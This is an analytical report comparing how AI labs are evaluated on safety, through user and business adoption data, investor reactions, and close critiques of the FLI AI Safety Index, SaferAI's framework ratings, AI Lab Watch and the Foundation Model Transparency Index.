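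Claude was also rising in Apple's store before the Pentagon acted, from 124th on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February. Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements and had recently made it easier for users to move their saved information from other chatbots. Similarweb, another data company, cautioned that politics might not explain the whole surge, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). Still, the OpenAI deal very likely caused most of the uninstalls, given their timing.

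Whether these users were rewarding safety depends on what "safety" means. Anthropic gave up business rather than drop a limit it had set, and this is some evidence that it keeps commitments under pressure. Astral Codex Ten quotes an IT manager who thought such a company would "probably" handle customers' data more carefully too. But the dispute was over how a customer could use the model, and it revealed little about how Anthropic tests models or protects them from theft. Astral Codex Ten also calls OpenAI's contract "substantially similar" to the one Anthropic wanted, so the two companies' limits may have differed less than users' reaction suggests.

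In the same week, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that weakened its commitment to pause development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the new version as the policy's most significant update yet. Claude's downloads soared, even though the weakened commitment bears much more directly on severe risks than the Pentagon contract does.

### What businesses buy

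Business customers were moving to Anthropic too. Ramp, which sells software for managing company expenses, tracks the share of its customers that pay for each lab's products. The figures below come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, *What drives AI adoption?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
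| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

Anthropic gained about 5 percentage points in February, nearly all of it before the Pentagon acted, and about 6 in March. The dispute may have helped a little, but it doesn't explain most of the growth. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that businesses had "shrugged it off". Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* later put Anthropic at 42.4 percent and OpenAI at 39.5 percent.

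Kharazian doubted that Anthropic would keep its lead because of high costs, frequent outages and customers' complaints that Claude had got worse. He also noted that OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks more cheaply, and that some of Ramp's fastest-growing vendors offered access to cheap open models. He didn't mention safety. His view is one economist's reading of spending data. A survey asking buyers how much a lab's safety record influenced them would be better evidence, but none seems to exist.

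Business spending also differs sharply from public trust. Google's Gemini leads the trust polls, but only 4.5 percent of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI in January. Ramp counts card and invoice payments for AI, so it may miss companies that get Gemini as part of a larger Google subscription.

### What investors respond to

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares during the Pentagon dispute, but traders could bet on Anthropic's value. Astral Codex Ten reports that in one such market, the estimate of Anthropic's value at its IPO fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance of a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90 percent to 76 percent, then recovered to 83 percent. Traders were judging whether the government could hurt Anthropic's business, and decided it probably couldn't.

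Investors don't seem to have minded the weaker pause commitment either. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth $380 billion when it removed the binding version of the commitment. In May it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's roughly $852 billion. Rapid growth in sales is enough to explain the rise, so it doesn't mean that investors welcomed the change.

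Research on listed companies has found something similar. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared stocks that tend to move with AI news to stocks that don't, around model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The AI-sensitive stocks outperformed the others by more around the releases than at other times, so investors appear to respond to news about capability.

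In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and tested whether stocks sensitive to each type of news earned different returns. Only misinformation had a reliable effect. The stocks most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point more per month than the least sensitive, after adjusting for standard risk factors. This effect may have more to do with regulation, because the largest peaks in the misinformation measure came from news about AI laws and policy. The articles didn't yield a usable measure for failures of AI systems, the category closest to lab safety.

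AI incidents can hurt share prices in other industries. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average short-term loss of 21 percent at five US firms, though five firms are too few to generalize from. No comparable study seems to exist for safety incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Large technology companies may feel much less of an effect. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, suggest that a single AI incident at Alphabet, Google's parent, may be too small relative to its revenue to matter to investors. They compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies told investors in official filings. For half of the incidents, the filings never mentioned that type of risk, either before or after the incident. The share omitted was highest, at 98 percent, for disinformation, concentration of power and other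 harms to society at large, compared with 33 percent for system failures.

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. Share prices probably also leave out harms that no one can make the company pay for. If a lab skips a safety test to release a model sooner, its investors gain from the earlier sales, while much of the added risk falls on people who own no shares.

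## How does an expert panel grade the labs?

For the AI Safety Index, experts read a file of evidence on each lab and give the lab a letter grade in each subject. The Future of Life Institute then converts the grades to numbers and averages them. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale that goes up to 4.3. No lab has scored above a C+ overall in any of the four editions since December 2024. The order of the top four labs is fairly solid, because it stays the same under most ways of weighting the subjects. But most of the evidence comes from the labs themselves, and their models' behavior makes up only a small part of the score.

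### How the institute arrives at a score

The institute first chose nine companies based on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026, whether each company was still investing in advanced models, and geography, since it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing. Mistral, a French lab, is the only European company and was new to the index.

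It then settled on 37 indicators, each of which covers one aspect of a company's conduct, such as whether outside experts can test a model before release. Thirty-five came from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use. The indicators fall into six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders take part.
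- **Current harms** (9): results on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, incidents and military work.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): the quality of the published framework, using criteria borrowed from SaferAI, another non-profit.
- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
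- **Information sharing** (10): what the company publishes, which voluntary agreements it has joined, and how it lobbies on safety laws.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and arranged it in grading sheets that put the companies side by side. The sheet on biological and chemical risks, for example, lists five kinds of test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.7, one of which used nine biology experts and two chemistry experts. In the same sheet, the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". The institute publishes the sheets with links to the sources.

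The staff also emailed each company a 35-question survey on 20 April. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing, the company's internal use of its models, and its safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

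Answering the institute's questions can hurt a company as well as help it. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It was also the only company to disclose when outside testing takes place relative to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess risks earlier. Labs that did not disclose their timing got no such advice, though some of them may do the same thing.

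Seven reviewers, most of them academics, received the sheets and survey answers on 3 June. Each graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. The institute set no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a current-harms grade mostly on benchmarks and another mostly on lawsuits. It asked them to grade against an absolute standard, so in principle every lab could earn an A.

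The rest is arithmetic:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

Each domain therefore counts for one-sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. A single reviewer can also noticeably change a lab's score. If one of four reviewers in a domain marks a lab a full letter higher, the lab gains 0.25 in that domain and about 0.04 overall.

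### The July 2026 grades

| Lab | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
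| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic led in five domains. Reviewers found its safety framework the most detailed, and only Anthropic published both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and a full account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI narrowly led in risk assessment because its tests cover a wider range of dangers. Apart from existential safety, Google DeepMind scored lowest on governance, where reviewers cited complaints of retaliation and employees' dissent over military contracts.

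A $375 million jury finding over children's safety lowered Meta's grade for current harms, and xAI failed that domain after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Mistral has published no safety framework, and reviewers found its leaders the most dismissive of severe risks.

The leaders' grades are low largely because the panel thinks the whole industry falls short. The panel found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers. Existential safety was the weakest domain. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The top three beat the others in this domain mainly because they have done more research and supported more outside researchers.

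The institute's report contradicts itself in several places:

- The summary says that no company "exceeds C-" in existential safety, but the highest grade in the table is D+. The sentence is literally true, though it suggests that some lab got a C-.
- The results section gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, while the table gives it as a C. The table is right, because a C+ starts at 2.3.
- The methodology summary mentions "eight companies" and then names nine.
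- The grading sheets treat V4 as DeepSeek's main model in one domain and V3.2 in another.
- The panel found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its main model. (Such a trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI's help.) But the sheet for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lists early results from one, possibly because the trial used an earlier model.

The Future of Life Institute also describes a simpler grading scale on its website, without pluses or minuses, which can't be the one used for these grades. Most of these inconsistencies look like editing mistakes, and the scores are probably unaffected. But outsiders can't recalculate the scores because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

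### Do different weights change the order?

Weighting the six domains equally is a judgment call, and someone might reasonably object to two of them. Information sharing rewards openness, which is different from safety. Existential safety concerns dangers from AI that doesn't exist yet, and some people think those dangers are remote.

The published letter grades are enough for a rough test. On the institute's scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Anthropic's six grades become 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Leaving out the 3.3 for information sharing lowers the average to 2.40, while leaving out the 1.3 for existential safety instead raises it to 2.80. The table shows the same calculations for the top four labs.

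| Lab | Official score | From letters | Without information sharing | Without existential safety | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 2.80 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 | 2.26 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.25 |

The order is the same in every column. But scores calculated from the letter grades are lower than the official scores for all nine labs, by between 0.06 and 0.31, because the Future of Life Institute rounds down. In December 2025, when it published domain scores to two decimal places, it gave Google DeepMind a C+ (2.3) for a 2.68 in risk assessment, just short of a B- (2.7). Further down the 2026 table, the rounding puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, which reverses their official order.

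Even allowing for rounding, removing either information sharing or existential safety wouldn't change the order of the top four labs. The closest pair is OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with OpenAI ahead by 0.27 in the official scores, or about 1.6 points when added up over six domains. Both got a B- for information sharing, so their exact scores there differ by less than 0.3. Their existential-safety scores differ by less than 0.7. Neither difference is large enough to account for OpenAI's lead, and the other pairs are further apart.

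In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. No weighting of these grades could therefore reverse that order, though some would produce ties. The known exception is OpenAI's small lead in risk assessment, which the letter grades don't show. Someone who cares almost entirely about how labs test for dangerous capabilities would have reason to rank OpenAI first.

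The lower rankings are much less secure. If the information-sharing domain is removed from the exact December 2025 scores, Meta rises from sixth place to fourth. It then scores 1.15, compared with 0.97 for xAI and 0.96 for Z.ai. Reviewers had marked Meta down in that domain because its leaders publicly dismissed existential risk and it lobbied hard against safety laws. So whether Meta ranked above xAI in that edition depended on whether a company's public statements and lobbying count as part of its safety.

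### What the indicators reward

Some of the 37 indicators measure what a lab discloses, and others measure its commitments, the processes it follows or the outcomes for its models and users. The institute doesn't sort them this way, and a few could fit in more than one group, so the count below is rough.

| Type | Example | Indicators | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishing system prompts | 8 | 17% |
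| Commitment | Signing the Seoul commitments | 10 | 34% |
| Process | Letting outsiders test a model before release | 14 | 40% |
| Outcome | Results on a safety benchmark | 5 | 9% |

The shares give equal weight to every indicator within a domain, but reviewers don't have to. Nearly all the risk assessment indicators measure process, and all four safety-framework indicators are commitments, because they are based on what the document promises. Information sharing has six disclosure indicators, three commitments and the company's lobbying, which fits best under process. All five outcome indicators are in current harms. Four are benchmarks, and the fifth is the company's record of major incidents.

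Outcomes therefore make up about a tenth of the score. It makes sense to look beyond them because the disasters that most concern the panel haven't happened, so it can only grade how labs prepare. But this lets a lab do well mainly through good documents. Signing a pledge can earn some credit even if the lab doesn't keep it. Mistral and Z.ai, for example, signed the Seoul commitments, and the grading sheets list their signatures next to a note that neither has published the framework it promised.

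Disclosure also affects the grades by far more than its 17 percent share, because reviewers learn about most processes from what labs publish. For example, the evidence on dangerous-capability tests comes from system cards.

Two of the information-sharing indicators concern the institute itself. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), companies that didn't engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain. The other is whether the company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter the institute issued in October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, as did a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI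 and Google DeepMind, but no leaders of those three companies did.

Neither indicator could affect the top of the table. With equal weights, going from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 to a lab's overall score. But the two indicators may well have decided fifth place, because Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 and has credit on both, while Alibaba Cloud has none.

The survey is a fair test of openness, even though the institute benefits from the answers. Grading labs on whether they endorse the statement is harder to defend. The institute reasons that endorsing it publicly commits a company to restraint, but a lab could oppose a ban for many reasons and still be very careful with its own models. This indicator therefore partly measures agreement with the institute's policy.

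### How the grades have changed since 2024

The table gives each lab's grades and scores as first published in each edition's report. Z.ai appeared as Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
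| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Full survey replies* | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

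Anthropic has led every time, and Meta is the only lab whose score has risen in every edition. OpenAI passed Google DeepMind in July 2025. It had declined to support the first edition but answered the survey for the second, and its transparency grade rose from D- to B. It also improved in other domains, but the institute had cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so it's hard to know how much OpenAI's safety work had improved.

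Moving one indicator to a different category can change the labs' scores. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted lobbying under governance, and reviewers gave it significant weight. By December it had moved lobbying to information sharing. Anthropic and xAI, which had earned credit for their stance on a California safety bill, both fell in governance, Anthropic from 3.70 to 2.82 and xAI from 1.85 to 1.20. The three labs that had lost marks for lobbying against safety laws all rose: OpenAI from 1.70 to 2.54, Google DeepMind from 1.00 to 1.80 and Meta from 0.85 to 1.28. All five changes were in the direction you would expect from moving lobbying, though some of the gains probably reflected real improvements, since Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and OpenAI had settled its new legal structure.

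DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within a year. In July 2025 the institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewards voluntary self-regulation and openness, which are less common among Chinese companies, and because China already regulates generative AI. For the next edition, the institute briefed reviewers on Chinese law, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel. DeepSeek's information-sharing score rose from 0 to 1.74. The July 2026 reviewers received a similar briefing and Zeng was still on the panel, but DeepSeek's information-sharing grade dropped to a D-.

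A likely explanation is that reviewers disagree about how to grade a lab when there is little evidence. When grading governance in 2026, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. With so little evidence, a half-point change near the bottom of the table may be due more to the panel than to the lab.

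Small changes near the top deserve the same caution. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in July 2026 when its score dropped by 0.03. One reviewer in a group of four could cause a bigger drop by changing one grade by one letter. Two of the eight reviewers had also left since December, and a new one had joined.

Average scores can also hide important changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July edition as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system had begun to erode, and the panel criticized all of the top four labs for weakening their pause commitments. But the top three labs' scores fell by no more than 0.07. Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer said that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The new framework was more detailed, which may have outweighed the lost commitment.

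### The index's limits and the institute's politics

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of the index's weaknesses. It can't verify what companies report, so it assumes their official statements are true. It often can't tell poor safety work from good work that a lab keeps private. It doesn't grade how well labs protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this, and it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture. It also thinks the current-harms domain understates real harm, because benchmarks miss problems such as users' delusions and self-harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

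The institute also acknowledges that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military work, but reviewers explicitly weighed the new indicator on military use only for Anthropic, whose "questionable military engagements" they criticized. Because individual grades are confidential, readers can't see how much the panel disagreed. A C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Confidentiality may help reviewers be candid about companies they deal with professionally, but the institute could publish the range of grades without naming the reviewers.

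A more serious objection is that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. According to the institute, its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, said at the index's launch that the aim was to give the public "a clear picture" of where the labs stood. By 2026 the institute was also describing the index as a way of "creating reputational pressure" on companies. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found the labs' lack of plans for superintelligence "kind of jarring".

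Several reviewers have strong public views too. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and when the 2026 grades came out, he called the labs' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". A skeptic could say the bad grades were predictable because an organization that wants superintelligence banned picked the questions and the graders.

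The institute responds that it chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and leaves the grading to them. For this reason, it favored academics and leaders of non-profits for the first edition. This addresses financial conflicts, but a reviewer with no stake in any lab can still have firm opinions about all of them. The public evidence file is a better defense, because critics can use it to argue against a particular grade.

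The institute's views probably affect how low the grades are more than how the labs rank. Removing existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's campaign, raises Anthropic's average from 2.55 to 2.80. It also raises the averages of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the four labs stay in the same order. So a reader who thinks the institute exaggerates the danger from superintelligence has good reason to doubt that the best lab deserves only a C+, but much less reason to doubt that Anthropic should rank above Google DeepMind on the evidence the panel saw.

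## What do scores based on company documents measure?

These scores measure how much a lab has promised in writing and how firmly, not whether it keeps those promises. A reckless lab with a good policy writer could therefore score well, while a careful lab that publishes little would score badly. The most detailed example comes from SaferAI, the French non-profit whose criteria the AI Safety Index panel uses for one of its six domains. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI and put Anthropic first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33.

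### How SaferAI scores a framework

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index decide for themselves what matters most, whereas SaferAI applies 65 criteria, weighted in advance, to every framework. This produces 780 scores for twelve companies. The researchers published more than 100,000 words of notes containing the quotations and reasoning behind the scores, along with suggestions for improvement, so anyone who thinks a score is unfair can check the passage behind it and challenge the result.

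The criteria come from a risk management scheme that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company that followed it would do roughly the following:

1. List the ways its models could cause serious harm, search for risks that nobody has thought of yet, and work out step by step how each harm could happen.
2. State the most risk it will accept, for example a yearly chance of less than 1 percent of causing more than $500 million in damage.
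3. Choose a measurable warning sign for each risk, usually a result on a capability test, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once a model shows that sign.
4. Stop developing or releasing the model if the safeguards fall short.
5. Give people who don't run the project the power to check and challenge these decisions.

SaferAI groups the criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (safeguards and their monitoring), and risk governance. Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

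One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They concede that reasonable people might still disagree about some scores, for example about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25 or 50.

### One criterion, from text to score

Criterion 3.2.1.2 covers how often a company repeats its tests for dangerous capabilities. Repeated tests matter because people keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its training, through better tools or further fine-tuning. For full marks, a company should set a schedule based on both time and the growth in computing power used for training, and explain its choice.

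In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised to assess a model comprehensively when it had four times the effective computing power of the last one tested, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The researchers quoted this promise and gave Anthropic 100 percent. Naver, a South Korean company, got 90 for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Microsoft got 75 for retesting at least every six months. OpenAI got 0, with the note "No relevant quotes found."

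The criterion counts for a quarter of the score for monitoring capabilities. That score counts for 40 percent of monitoring as a whole, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total:

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125

The criterion adds 1.25 points to Anthropic's overall score and nothing to OpenAI's. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about 1 point overall. If OpenAI had added a short paragraph with the same schedule, it would have tied with Anthropic or moved slightly ahead without running any more tests.

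The example also shows that the criterion has little to do with strictness. Anthropic earned full marks partly for a passage stating that it had lengthened the interval from three months to six. Naver, whose interval is three months, scored lower. The scores didn't depend on whether Anthropic ran its tests on time or on how often OpenAI tests its models in practice.

### The results

The table gives the scores in percent.

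| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 7 | 13 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 |
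| Nvidia | 16 | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| *Median* | 18 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 |
| *Best of all twelve* | 54 | 75 | 54 | 47 | 39 |

(In one passage the paper credits Meta with 30 percent for analysis and evaluation, but the scores for the individual criteria support the 27 shown here.)

For the last row, the researchers took the highest score that any company got on each criterion and combined them using the same weights. A company that copied every best practice from its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, probably because other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades and AI companies could adopt them. In analysis and evaluation, the best practices add up to only 39 percent, and some of the methods a company would need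 may not exist yet.

Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, and no AI company has come close to meeting it, so a score of 34 percent isn't equivalent to a failing exam mark. Graders with a different standard can be much more lenient. The Future of Life Institute panel, for example, gave a later version of Anthropic's framework a B-.

The gaps all the companies share are the most solid findings, because they don't depend on whether a paragraph deserves 25 or 50. No company promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference, so all twelve got 0 on that criterion. Nine got 0 for processes to discover unknown risks, and the other three got no more than 10. None scored above 22 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage,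 but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. The median score for safeguards against a model escaping human control was 6 percent.

The ranking of the companies calls for more caution. Amazon got the highest score for security, 74 percent, after describing its security for nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. xAI got 0 because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon's models may well be harder to steal, but these scores are weak evidence of it because they mainly measure how much detail each company gave.

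G42's third place is also awkward, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The researchers disclose this in a footnote, and readers can check their reasoning, so the connection isn't proof of favoritism. But it suggests that a company can score well if it knows what the graders want to read. G42 got 90 percent each for its management risk committee and its promise of annual external audits. Its score would be the same whether or not it follows through, though if it does, SaferAI's advice will have done some good.

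Companies outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies. They also suggest that the high scores may arise because companies with less capable models face less pressure to carry out their promises, and so can more easily make ambitious ones.

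### How the rules affect the scores

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered everything the companies had published, including system cards and research papers. The next round, in July 2025, covered only safety frameworks, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell. Meta's rose from 14 to 22 percent, as MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reports. Because the scope had changed, these changes in score can't be attributed to the companies alone.

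The change was reasonable because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once, and large labs publish far more than small ones. But the narrower scope leaves out real work. Anthropic described in 2022 how it had people probe its models for unexpected dangers, yet it got 0 for identifying unknown risks because it didn't promise to do this in its framework.

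Small changes in the wording of a criterion can also change scores. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a July 2025 table of scores on nearly identical criteria, gave xAI 57 percent for setting a risk tolerance, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 13 percent. The earlier version required a company to define its tolerance for "most" risks, and the later one required it for all of them. xAI names a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons or cyberterrorism, but it has none for losing control of a model. The difference accounts for nearly 4 points in xAI's overall score, which is only 16.

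xAI also replaced its framework in August 2025, so the new wording may not be the whole explanation. But the changes to the framework that Stelling and colleagues list mostly concern outside testing and vaguer language, and none of them affected the scores for risk tolerance.

SaferAI doesn't seem to have published newer ratings, and its scores are going out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent is for its May 2025 policy. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Losing all of the roughly 1.6 points it earned on the pause criterion would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI if nothing else had changed. But both companies have made other changes since the ratings, so the 2025 scores don't show which has the better framework now.

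### Scoring a document and scoring conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company can earn marks for defining a capability threshold even if a dangerous model would fall below it, or for promising an outside audit even if the auditor it hires lacks the expertise. The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. The researchers gave xAI 75 percent for its promises to report publicly on risks, but they note that it released Grok 4 without a system card despite having committed to share its test results.

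A lab can also do more than it writes down, and then its score will be too low. The researchers reply that they chose practices companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is fair as a judgment of the framework but less fair as a judgment of the lab, especially on security, where a company might have good reasons to keep details from potential thieves.

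California's SB 53 makes the documents somewhat more informative, because a large developer that violates its own framework now faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines are small for companies this large, but they give them some reason not to make empty promises. They also give a company's lawyers a reason to change "will" to "may", which could lower the lab's scores even if its practices stay the same.

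Scoring conduct would require different evidence. For the criterion on testing schedules, an auditor could check Anthropic's records to see whether it ran the tests on time. To find out whether the tests were any good, the auditor would have to try to get dangerous help from a model that had passed them. In the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review could not show whether the procedures worked.

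### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch was a weighted scorecard, like SaferAI's, but it covered much more than frameworks, and one person decided the scores. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Their study scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21 to 20, because Meta made more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind often used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues say that broader scorecards also count factors such as safety research and system cards.

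An unsafe lab would therefore have found it harder to score well on AI Lab Watch through good writing alone. Stein-Perlman could also compare a lab's documents with its models. Stelling and colleagues cite his site for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, a month after releasing the model. A careful lab that said little would still have scored low, because he had only public evidence.

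The design's obvious weakness is that everything, including the weights, depended on one person's judgment. Stein-Perlman himself distrusted the numbers. He hasn't maintained the site since September 2025, so its scores don't reflect labs' later policy changes.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of foundation models (large, general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) on openness itself. The latest edition (Stanford CRFM, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators of what a company discloses. One indicator in the original 2023 edition was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays the people who label and prepare its training data (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024).

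A company can satisfy an indicator like that by publishing a very low wage. Because the whole index measures disclosure, an unsafe lab could score high by being open about its poor practices, and a careful lab that disclosed little would score low. This is a reason not to use the index as a safety ranking, though it isn't a flaw in a measure of transparency. IBM came first in the latest edition but isn't among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI scored.

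The index avoids one problem that SaferAI has. A company's published promise to test a model doesn't show that it will run the test. The index measures disclosure, so when a company publishes an accurate wage figure, the researchers have observed the conduct they want to measure.

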